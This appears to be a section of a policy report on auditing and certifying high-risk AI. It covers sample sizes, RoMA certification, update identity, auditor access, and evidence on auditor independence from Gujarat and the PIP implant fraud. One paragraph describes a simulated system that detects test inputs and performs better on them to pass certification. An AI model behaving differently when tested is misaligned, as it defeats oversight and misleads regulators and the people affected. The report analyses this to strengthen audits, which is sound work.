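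To make the 1% claim for this group, the assessor needs 299 of its CVs. Because the group makes up 2% of applicants, a random sample of all applicants would need 14,950 CVs (299 / 0.02) to include that many on average. A sample of that size has about an even chance of including enough, and the assessor would need roughly 16,400 CVs to be 95% sure of getting 299 from the group.

She can avoid most of this work by deliberately picking CVs from the group, if she can identify its members and enough examples exist. But she has many groups to consider, and to be 95% confident about twenty at once, she would need 597 clean trials in each.

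Enlarging an overall test does not reveal a high failure rate among a small group of users. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) considers a system that fails 15% of the time for 2% of its users and 2% of the time for everyone else, when the permitted rate is 5%. The system passes an overall test of 400 trials about 80% of the time and one of 1,600 trials almost always, because its average failure rate is below 5%.

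### When the assumptions fail

The formula makes three assumptions that are doubtful in practice: that the test cases come from the conditions of real use, that the trials are independent, and that the system stays the same.

Suppose the CV tool misreads 1% of ordinary CVs and 11% of CVs with career breaks. If 30% of real applicants have had a break, its failure rate is 4%. If only 10% of the test CVs show one, the measured rate will be about 2%, however many CVs the assessor uses. A company that describes its own customers has a reason to make them look like easier cases than they are. In deVadoss's simulations, companies that could misstate the mix of cases raised an unacceptable system's chance of passing from 0.2% to 46%. Fining them according to the gap between the stated and the real mix cut that chance to about 1%, but such a fine works only if the regulator can observe real use. China's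 filing regime has the same weakness, because the company writes its own test questions.

Auditors can easily overestimate how many of their trials are independent. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had an AI model look for faults they had planted in 24 medical programs. It audited each program three times and found the fault in 69 of 72 audits. But the three audits of a program always agreed, so Liu and Yang counted 24 independent trials instead of 72. This lowered the bottom of their 95% confidence interval from roughly 88% to 80%. Similarly, a tester who makes 300 CVs by changing the names and ages on 100 originals may have little more than 100 independent trials. If the tester finds no failures, 100 trials support a 95% upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate, instead of the 1% that 300 would support.

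The third assumption can fail even without an update, if the system behaves differently during a test. deVadoss considers a system that detects every test input and fails 60% less often on those inputs. If its true failure rate is 6% and the limit is 5%, it passes 74% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a system that cannot detect tests. The proposed remedy is to choose cases at random from real use and keep the choice secret until afterwards. This works only if an independent assessor can judge the outcomes later, and it cannot replace an assessment before the system's first use.

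### A proposal to certify a failure rate

None of the general laws on high-risk AI described earlier specifies an acceptable failure rate. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate that would. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of input variation the system must tolerate, ε. For a car's emergency braking system, ε might cover glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. The developer then uses two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. The system passes if that limit is no higher than δ.

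With RoMA, an assessor takes one image that the system classifies correctly and makes many copies, each altered by no more than ε. For each copy, she records the highest confidence score the system gives any wrong answer. She then checks whether these scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation. If they do, she can calculate from the curve how often a wrong answer would score high enough to cause an error, even if none of the copies caused one. RoMA can therefore estimate small probabilities from fewer trials than simply counting errors would require. gRoMA repeats the process for a random sample of images, averages the results and adds a margin of error based on Hoeffding's inequality. Neither tool requires access to the system's internals.

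The evidence for this method is thin. Researchers earlier compared RoMA with exact calculations on 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, and the results differed by less than 1%. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and ran out of time on slightly larger networks. In a test of language models with typing errors, RoMA's estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of the true values, but the scores often failed the bell-curve check, so the formal guarantee did not apply. The braking system example only illustrates the procedure and includes no measurements.

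Levy and Perl take their example of δ from aviation, where critical functions may fail at most once in a billion hours. gRoMA could not practically verify a rate that low. Hoeffding's inequality, in its standard form, requires about 23,000 images to estimate an average to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, and more than two billion billion to estimate it to within one in a billion. The aviation figure is also a rate per hour, while gRoMA produces a rate per altered image, so someone would have to convert one into the other. The sample contains only images that the system classified correctly before they were altered, so the certificate does not cover pedestrians the system misses in perfect conditions.

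The proposal usefully separates estimating a failure rate, which engineers can do, from deciding how many missed pedestrians are acceptable, which they have no special right to do. Levy and Perl compare this decision to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. They want the authority to choose δ in public and record its reasons, but they leave the procedure to governments. Under the EU's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy, the provider makes much the same decision in its internal documents.

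### Whether an updated system is still the certified one

A test result holds only for the version tested, so a company that later changes its software needs some reason to believe the result still applies. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it nightly for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers make changes of their own. Accuracy remains stable and the provider insists it's the same system, but many clinicians want a new assessment. Twelve institutions have licences for the program, so it's also unclear whether evidence from one hospital's copy applies to the others.

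Ferrario argues that an AI system remains the same system if it has the same technical function, must meet the same requirements for working properly in its setting, and meets them to the same degree. The triage program is a new system by these criteria, unless the provider had planned the changes. Stable accuracy doesn't settle the dispute, because the criteria also cover fairness and explanations. Read literally, however, the criteria are too strict, because an update that only improved accuracy would also create a new system. deVadoss is even stricter and holds that any change to the model, its instructions or its tools ends the certified claim. EU law, by contrast, requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification.

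An inspector may not know that the software has changed. *KBF* (2026) describes a check for online services. The inspector asks the service a fixed set of questions with numerical answers and counts how many answers differ from the reference model's. A statistical test then shows whether there are more differences than the reference model's own inconsistency would explain. This can show that the model has been replaced, but not whether the new one is worse.

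The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approves some updates to AI devices in advance. Its guidance on AI in medical devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer with an authorised plan can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their effects. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, it does not give the manufacturer general permission to let software learn on its own, add new uses or replace the model without restriction.

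At least one company has used such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports on an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out. The developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used for training, and checked that it was not inferior to the old version for particular groups of patients. The FDA had therefore approved both the original version and a rule for accepting new ones.

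The EU's exemption for changes that the provider planned at the first assessment is based on a similar idea. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be.

Even a detailed change plan can involve repeated testing, and each test gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, at least one of fourteen will probably get through. deVadoss simulated series of 24 tests in which some versions had failure rates exactly at the limit. When every test used the same standard, at least one of those versions wrongly passed in 23% of the series. Halving the permitted error after each test reduced this to 1%, but only 21% of the good versions passed. A change plan should therefore limit how many versions a company may try and how often it may reuse the same test data.

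A change plan also does not detect a system that gets worse without an update, for instance because the patients have changed. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, according to *AEGIS*, an article on supervising medical AI after approval. Manufacturers generally leave these devices unchanged after approval. A gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event, so the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture it.

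### What each kind of access allows an auditor to conclude

The methods described so far require only black-box access, which lets an auditor choose inputs and see the outputs. Auditors sometimes get less access than this and sometimes much more.

| Access | What the auditor can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Totals from the company, such as right and wrong decisions for each group | Error rates for those groups, if the totals are correct | Whether the data is complete, and how the system treats other cases |
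| Black box: inputs and outputs | That certain failures exist, and a limit on their rate if the assumptions hold | Unusual failures, and the reasons for any failure |
| White box: the model's parameters and internal calculations, with permission to retrain it | More about its worst behaviour and hidden abilities | Full guarantees for large models, and the developer's intentions |
| Background: training data, code, records and internal tests | Likely causes of faults, and whether the company acted responsibly | How the finished system behaves |

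Between black-box and white-box access lies grey-box access, where the auditor sees some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. They argue that the same training data or training method can produce models that behave differently, so only the finished model provides direct evidence of its behaviour. They compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, and having access to its parameters to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component.

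Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that high-stakes audits require more than the ability to query a system and observe its outputs. An auditor with white-box access, which includes the model's internal workings, can calculate which small change to an input is most likely to cause an error, instead of guessing. She can also retrain a copy on a few harmful examples, which often brings back abilities that the developer had tried to remove. To test whether a chatbot adapts its answers to a user's politics, an auditor with black-box access can only compare example conversations. If an auditor with white-box access can show that the model's internal calculations contain no trace of the user's politics, she has much stronger evidence that the chatbot does not adapt its answers to them. Methods for analyzing these calculations are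 still immature, especially for large models.

Liu and Yang's experiment suggests that internal access matters less for small models. They planted three kinds of fault, such as underestimating the risk for one group, in programs that predicted the outcome of a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could only query the programs. When the researchers also gave it the parameters of two of them, its descriptions became barely more accurate. But the planted faults were large, and the auditor's instructions named the three kinds. The auditor also reported many problems that had not been planted, and 60% of those that Liu and Yang could check failed the test they had set in advance, mostly because the problem was real but tiny.

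The two papers are compatible, because a scoring program with 25 inputs is far easier to explore than a language model that accepts any text. EU rules let notified bodies inspect a model's parameters only as a last resort. This restriction therefore has little effect on an audit of a simple scoring program and a larger effect on an audit of a language model. Extra data or computing power can sometimes make up for limited access, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) proposes a way to measure when they can.

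Documents can show an auditor the design choices behind a system's behavior. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes" when ranking posts. The company's own data scientists later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the ranking formula could have asked the company to justify the weighting, while someone testing the finished product would have had to guess why such posts ranked highly.

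But the company writes the documents. Verma and colleagues report that many developers see documentation as slow and optional, so records are often incomplete. Incentives may also be a problem. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses an economic model to show that a seller could profit by meeting the visible requirements exactly while doing too little to prevent harm, particularly if its customers can't easily switch to a competitor. The model doesn't show how common this is. In it, independent audit rights lead the seller to do more to prevent harm.

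An audit report should state what access the auditor had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes access in its four levels of assurance for developers of the most advanced models. The second level requires months of work, grey-box access, extensive internal documents and interviews with staff from several departments.

### Can a threshold measure fairness?

Critics doubt that a regulator can reduce fairness and fundamental rights to a pass mark, because there is less agreement about what counts as unfair treatment than there is among doctors about what counts as a missed tumour. Whether a difference between groups is unlawful may depend on the reason for it and on the alternatives. Burnat and Davidson cite legal research by Wachter and colleagues, who concluded that automated checks cannot fully replace an assessment in context. Levy and Perl exclude fairness from their certificate.

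Choosing a measure is also a moral choice. Suppose that 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants are qualified, and a tool selects exactly those 80 people. It makes no errors for either group, but it selects women at only 60% of the rate for men. It would pass a test of equal error rates and do badly on the impact ratio, which New York City uses. Neither measure tests whether the employer's definition of "qualified" was fair. Casper and colleagues warn that a tool can also pass simple statistical tests while relying on biased reasoning. Rights belong to individuals, so a low average error rate does not justify wrongly refusing someone asylum.

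Passing an audit threshold does not prove that a system is fair, but the threshold can still set a standard of evidence. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a legal case, in which the law starts from a presumption and the threshold determines how much evidence the other side needs to overturn it. Suppose that a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 48 of 200 women, a gap of six percentage points with a margin of error of about nine. If the law presumes that the tool treats the groups equally, this evidence is too weak to show otherwise. If the company instead has to show that the gap is below ten points, the same evidence is too weak for that as well. The outcome therefore depends on the presumption, which lawmakers should choose.

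Under this approach, a company whose tool exceeds the threshold has to explain the difference, and a person judges the explanation. A company whose tool falls below the threshold can still face a complaint. This approach uses statistics to find patterns while keeping the contextual assessment that the critics want.

Tests cannot settle some questions about rights. Even if a system that searches crowds for faces never made a mistake, people would still disagree about whether the police should use it.

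## Experiments and past cases on who hires and checks the auditor

A competent auditor may still report a false result or skip a test. The risk is greatest when the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, because a strict auditor may lose clients. The EU AI Act lets most providers that need a notified body choose their own, and the American verifier schemes also leave the choice to companies. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from outside AI, including a randomised trial with pollution auditors in India and the case of PIP, a French maker of breast implants whose certifier missed a fraud for more than seven years.

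### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for heavily polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

The written rules were strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report. Yet plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200–300. The average price was about $480, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly $800. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

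Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. They took all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit from a private firm. For 2009 and 2010 they randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

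1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year only, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

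Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at some plants audited under the old rules, without telling the auditors in advance. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with a second team's findings under both sets of rules.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dust and soot readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
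| The same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old rules, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit for dust and soot, but the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks would have shown the same cluster if the plants had really been aiming for the limit. They did not, so the auditors had evidently made up many of their numbers.

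The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new ones. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore can't explain the drop in false reports.

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at those under the old rules, mostly because of lower water pollution. This result is less certain than the one on false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules contributed to it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

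The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the plants that reduced their pollution were the worst polluters. These plants probably responded to honest reports because they had the most reason to fear penalties. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of its actions against readings over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of its actions against readings only slightly above the limit.

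### Which change can take the credit?

The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A common fund paid the auditors under the new rules, but they also faced back-checks, had no say in which plants they audited and later earned bonuses for accuracy. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of audit systems in other fields and their lessons for AI, therefore goes too far in citing the trial as evidence that auditors are more accurate when a common fund pays them.

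The timing of the accuracy bonus gives some evidence of its separate effect. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. Since real pollution had been falling at those plants, the most likely explanation is that auditors became more honest. But the bonus started everywhere at once, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

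Back-checks may help even without any change in who hires the auditor. Under the old rules, which let plants choose and pay their audit firms, firms reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently been back-checked. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and they expect back-checks alone to be a weak incentive, because an auditor who depends on plants for work still gains from a reputation for leniency. They also expect higher fees alone to achieve little, since an unsupervised auditor could keep the extra money.

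Several conditions in Gujarat would be hard to reproduce for AI. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so a second technician can repeat the first one's measurement. A regulator could also recalculate a hiring tool's error rate or impact ratio if it had the same data and software version. It couldn't easily check a judgement that human oversight was "appropriate" this way, because two honest assessors might disagree.

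Assigning auditors was also easy in Gujarat because more volunteered than the trial needed and each visit took about a day. A thorough audit of an advanced AI model can take months, and few people can do one. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. About 30% of the plants filed no audit report in each year under either set of rules, so making auditors independent doesn't solve the problem of companies that ignore the duty to have an audit.

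### How the PIP fraud escaped 13 checks

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants that needed approval from a notified body, and it chose the German certification company TÜV Rheinland. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, describes TÜV's two tasks. TÜV assessed PIP's quality system for design, manufacture and final inspection, and first approved it in 1997. In 2004, after EU law had moved breast implants into the highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design file, which named an approved gel from the supplier Nusil. TÜV issued the certificate 19 days after PIP submitted the file.

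By then the file was already false, because PIP had been filling many of its implants with a different, unapproved silicone gel since October 2002. Its staff hid the gel when they learned that an audit was coming, and deleted purchases of it from the computer records. TÜV made 13 checks at PIP between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*. French health inspectors discovered the fraud during a two-day visit in March 2010. Some 400,000 women worldwide reportedly had the implants (DW, *German can't claim compensation over faulty breast implants*).

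PIP hid its purchases of the unapproved gel but did not fake purchases of Nusil, the approved gel. In 2004 it bought no Nusil gel but made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV's auditors had reviewed the purchasing department during their visits and could have noticed the discrepancy in November of that year.

TÜV argued that its job was to check by sampling whether PIP followed its approved procedures. It said that comparing gel purchases with production would have required auditors to separate one gel from many other raw materials and allow for old stock and cancelled orders, which made sense only if they already suspected something. It also said that PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other makers' between 2002 and 2007. If that is right, injury reports alone would not have exposed the fraud for years, which made the purchasing records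 more important.

The PIP case is therefore better evidence about announced visits and narrow audits than about payment. The court found TÜV negligent but did not find that it had overlooked anything to keep a client.

### What the courts required of the certifier

PIP went into liquidation within weeks of the inspection, so women who wanted compensation sued TÜV. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000, and the German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the medical device directive required. The court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) found that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. However, if there was evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect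 patients, but that national law determines when they must pay compensation.

National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that certifiers could rely on the manufacturer's data and did not have to inspect product quality at the factory, DW reported. In France, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found TÜV liable in February 2021. Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) explains that the mismatch between gel and implants called for further investigation, and that unannounced checks would inevitably have exposed the fraud. The court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

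A Paris court also held TÜV liable that May, but only for September 2006 to April 2010, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* reported. The Cour de cassation ruled on both cases on 25 May 2023. In the Aix case, it confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duty of vigilance. But it set aside the award of damages because the lower court had made TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began, and it sent that question to an appeal court in Lyon. In the Paris case, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° Z 22-11.541* (2023) found the opposite mistake, because the missing gel purchases had been visible before September 2006 and the duty to investigate could have arisen earlier.

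The same certifier's work on the same product led to liability in France but not in Germany. Women who received their implants in 2004 were still waiting nearly twenty years later for courts to settle how much compensation they would get. Such liability compensates some victims, but a certifier that expects a lawsuit in fifteen years, with an uncertain result, may not audit much more carefully today.

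The French reasoning also relied on the auditors' admission that they had checked the purchasing records. An auditor who never opened them might have had a better defence, although a court could also treat that omission as negligence. A law that makes auditors liable for warning signs should therefore specify which records they must examine, so that they have no incentive to examine fewer.

### How medical device law changed

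The first response was a voluntary recommendation from the European Commission, reproduced by Lexaris, that notified bodies visit manufacturers without notice, or visit a key supplier or subcontractor if that would be more effective. A new law then replaced the old directive. According to Mezher (2017), in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*, the PIP case heavily influenced that revision.

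The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), as adopted, requires notified bodies to make an unannounced audit at least once every five years and to test a sample of products during it. For devices in the highest risk class, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials match the number of finished devices. At PIP in 2004, that check would have found 20,000 implants but no approved gel. The same person generally may not lead or attend a manufacturer's audits for more than three years in a row, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body.

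The AI Act adopted less of this, and its Annex VII doesn't mention unannounced audits. This matters because an AI company can also sell something other than what the assessor approved. It could run the certified version of a face-recognition system during audits and give customers a cheaper model. An assessor could look for this by comparing the version in the technical file with deployment logs, or by sending test images through an ordinary customer's account. These checks don't require a factory visit, so assessors could do them more often than once every five years.

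### Evidence on the separate safeguards

Evidence from outside Gujarat also shows that clients choose lenient auditors. Studies reviewed by Raji and colleagues found that car owners avoid emissions-testing stations that have failed their vehicles, and that stations competing for customers become more lenient. Stations with more opportunities to sell the owner other services also passed more cars that should have failed. ISO addresses part of that problem by banning certifiers from advising a client and then certifying the same management system, but a certifier can still hope the client will hire it for the next certificate.

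The evidence for rotating auditors is weaker. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. But studies of mandatory rotation in accounting have found mixed results, partly because new auditors know less about the company. Gujarat's old system limited each audit firm to three years at the same plant, and the false reports continued. Rotation can end a friendship between auditor and client, but the new auditor still has to please clients to get work. Replacing the lead auditor while keeping the firm, as EU medical device law requires, preserves more of the expertise.

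The evidence for surprise visits is stronger. Patients at 205 English hospitals rated the hospitals as cleaner while inspections were taking place, which suggests that inspectors who announce their visits see hospitals in better condition than usual. Another study found that unannounced visits revealed more about the quality of care in nursing homes, while announced visits could be better for identifying organisational problems. An AI assessor may need both kinds of visit, because engineers have to prepare files and explain a system before anyone can test it without warning.

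Publishing results has had uneven effects. Food businesses complied better after publication in one study, but other disclosure schemes achieved nothing, and some restaurant grades became inflated. Secrecy, however, can keep outsiders from seeing how little an audit covered. When the hiring-software company HireVue commissioned an audit of its product, the auditor reviewed the documents for one of HireVue's assessments without independently evaluating its data or models. HireVue controlled publicity about the result and required people to sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the report.

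### An oversight board for AI auditors

Raji and colleagues propose that a board supervise AI auditors, either within a public agency or as a separate public-interest institution. The board would decide what audits must cover, set professional standards and discipline auditors who broke them. It could also decide whether auditors must rotate and whether they may sell other services to their clients, and it might vet auditors before they got access to confidential systems. Under the proposal, a regulator or accreditation body would select the auditor, or a central fund would pay the fee, and a register would list audit results with at least a summary of each report.

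One proposed model for overseeing AI auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Enron had also paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, large consulting fees. The board inspects the work of accounting firms, and studies have linked its inspections to better audits and to weaker auditors leaving the market. Firms can keep a defect out of the published report by correcting it within 12 months, which gives them a reason to act quickly.

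But the companies under audit still choose and pay their accountants. The accounting board's record is therefore evidence that supervision can improve client-paid audits, but it provides little evidence about a central fund. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is selective and mainly from the US, and that they consider each safeguard separately, although the safeguards may depend on one another.

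Later lawmakers have mostly let companies keep choosing their own auditors. California, for example, dropped the state commission from its bill on private verifiers, and companies that want verification there will choose and pay their own verifier.

India went further with its Environment Audit Rules of 2025, which provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. An agency certifies and registers the auditors and monitors their performance, but industries can also hire them for their own compliance work, according to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). If the same auditor can do both kinds of work, a plant it inspects for the regulator could later hire it.

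### The case for auditors that clients pay

When companies pay their own auditors, the government doesn't need a new tax or public fund to cover the cost of regulation. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves. They estimated the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but describe these figures as far from definitive. A similar calculation for AI would be harder because few people have estimated the monetary cost of a wrongly rejected job application.

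Letting companies choose their assessor can also save time. They can hire one as soon as their product is ready and switch if it is too slow. If companies had to use an assigned assessor, a delay there could keep a useful medical program off the market, which is a serious concern when notified bodies for medical devices are already scarce.

Expertise may be the best reason to let clients choose their auditors. A company knows which assessors understand its kind of software, while an official assigning them at random could send a credit-scoring specialist to examine a tumour detector. Audits also tend to improve as the auditor learns about the client, and Duflo and colleagues accept that complex work may call for assignments longer than a year. They add that reputation gives auditors a stronger reason to be accurate in markets with only a few large firms. Even in Gujarat, some evidence suggested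 that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But Duflo and colleagues think reputation alone was not enough to keep reporting reliable in concentrated American markets.

Most of these advantages don't require the client to choose the auditor. Companies can pay the full cost through a fee to the regulator, which then pays the auditor. The regulator can pick an auditor at random from those qualified for the particular technology, appoint it for three years and replace it if it misses a deadline. Where only one or two auditors are qualified, random assignment changes little, and the fee and the checks on their work matter more.

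For AI, back-checks are the best place to start. They work whoever hires the auditor, they need far fewer experts than a new audit of every system, and their results would show whether AI auditors are making their reports too favourable. A regulator could have a second team repeat the calculations in a random tenth of audits, without warning, and publish how often the results differed. If client-paid auditors turned out to be much too favourable, the regulator could assign auditors to half the companies at random, as in Gujarat, and compare the two groups before changing the rules for everyone.

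## Voluntary certification schemes and trial assessments

Several governments and research groups have tried out AI assessments that no law required. These trials show how much work an assessment takes and what faults it can find. The take-up of voluntary certificates gives some idea of how much companies want them.

### An emotion-reading program and the Fraunhofer catalogue

Autischer and colleagues published unusually full measurements from their trial of the Fraunhofer catalogue. The program they assessed is part of RIOT, an art installation in which a visitor watches an interactive film while a webcam records their face. The course of the film depends on whether the program detects anger, fear, calm or surprise.

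The researchers had already tried to certify the original program, EmoPy, and it failed to meet several requirements. Nobody was developing EmoPy any more, so they could list its faults but not correct them. For the new trial they took four steps:

1. They rebuilt the old model from its published documentation, to have a baseline they could change.
2. They tested the baseline against the catalogue's questions on reliability and fairness.
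3. They changed the model and its training data to correct the faults.
4. They tested the new version and answered the questions again.

The baseline was right about 54% of the time, which is mediocre but well above the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common emotions. Testing then showed that the model barely distinguished between the four, which the accuracy figure had hidden. It typically gave its chosen emotion a probability of only about 27%. The training photographs also had no information on race, sex or age, which made a fairness check impossible, so the researchers estimated these characteristics with another program, FairFace. They found that the photographs showed mostly white and middle-aged people.

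They replaced the model with a much larger one and added a third collection of photographs. They also altered copies of the photographs to imitate poor lighting, blur and head coverings.

| Measure | Baseline | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Confidence in the chosen emotion | 27% | 79% |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not reported | 70% and 66% |
| Accuracy for white, Asian and African-American faces | Not reported | Nearly 70%, 67% and 62% |
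| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not reported | 46% |
| Accuracy on blurred images | Not reported | 55% |

The new version exceeded the 60% minimum accuracy, and the researchers considered the differences between the sexes and races acceptable. They concluded that it met the catalogue's requirements on both topics.

Some of these results are weaker than they look. The two accuracy figures come from different sets of photographs, so the improvement may be larger or smaller than 14 points. The researchers counted the rise in confidence as a gain in reliability, but a well-calibrated model is about as confident as it is accurate. If 79% is the average for all test images, the new version is overconfident. The fairness results depend on whether FairFace classified people's race, sex and age correctly. Accuracy here means agreement with the photographs' labels, which may not match what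 the people in them felt.

The pass also involved judgement. A stricter assessor could have failed the program over the gap of nearly eight points between white and African-American faces. The researchers left the poor result for people over 70 uncorrected because they could not find more photographs and older people were not the installation's main audience. That is defensible for an art exhibit, but they accept that the program would need correcting before anyone certified it for other uses.

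Even a perfect result would not have counted as an EU conformity assessment. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and the trial did not cover the quality management system, the plan for monitoring after sale or the signed declaration that the AI Act requires. For now, a notified body would also have to assess an emotion-recognition system, as with other biometric uses.

The trial's most useful finding for regulators is that somebody had to run the model to discover the 27% confidence. The catalogue relies mainly on documents, and EmoPy's documents did not reveal the problem. A provider following the EU's internal control procedure could find its paperwork in order and miss the same fault.

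### Singapore brings in outside testers

In the Fraunhofer trial, the assessors judged a system they had built. Singapore organised a larger exercise in which outsiders did the testing. In 2022, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had released AI Verify, a voluntary framework with free software for companies to test their own systems. AI Verify compares a company's claims about a system with eleven principles, such as fairness and robustness, and sets no pass mark. IMDA later set up a non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, to develop such tools.

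In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. They matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and the foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* reports that they represented ten industries.

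The organisers admitted only applications that used at least one large language model, or a similar model that also handles images or sound. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, which excluded mere prototypes. The tester could not be the organisation that had built or deployed the application. The tester had to test the whole application, not just the underlying model, and was not to focus on checking the company's procedures.

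The AI Verify Foundation gives two reasons for testing whole applications rather than the model alone. One is context, since a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented answers than a company's internal help desk. The other is complexity, since a working application connects the model to databases and other software, and each connection can fail. A medical assistant might recommend the wrong dose because it retrieved an outdated guideline, a fault that the developer's safety tests of the model would not reveal.

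Expert judgement was the hardest part of testing to automate. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that IMDA and the foundation found human experts essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. Shameek Kundu, who leads the foundation, said the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust". Software can generate thousands of test questions, but someone who knows the field has to decide which wrong answers would hurt a patient. Better testing tools may therefore make assessors faster without reducing the need for specialists in medicine, finance or hiring.

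The foundation reports that participants spent "hundreds of hours". If that figure includes all the work, it comes to fewer than 60 hours per application, so these tests were probably closer to a first inspection than a thorough audit.

The organisers published their findings on 29 May 2025, together with 17 case studies that concentrate on testing methods and the difficulties of each industry. Applications did not have to meet a pass requirement, because the organisers wanted material for future standards, a basis for a testing market and ideas for software. The pilot is therefore good evidence that outside testers can work on systems in real use, but it was not designed to measure how many such systems are unsafe.

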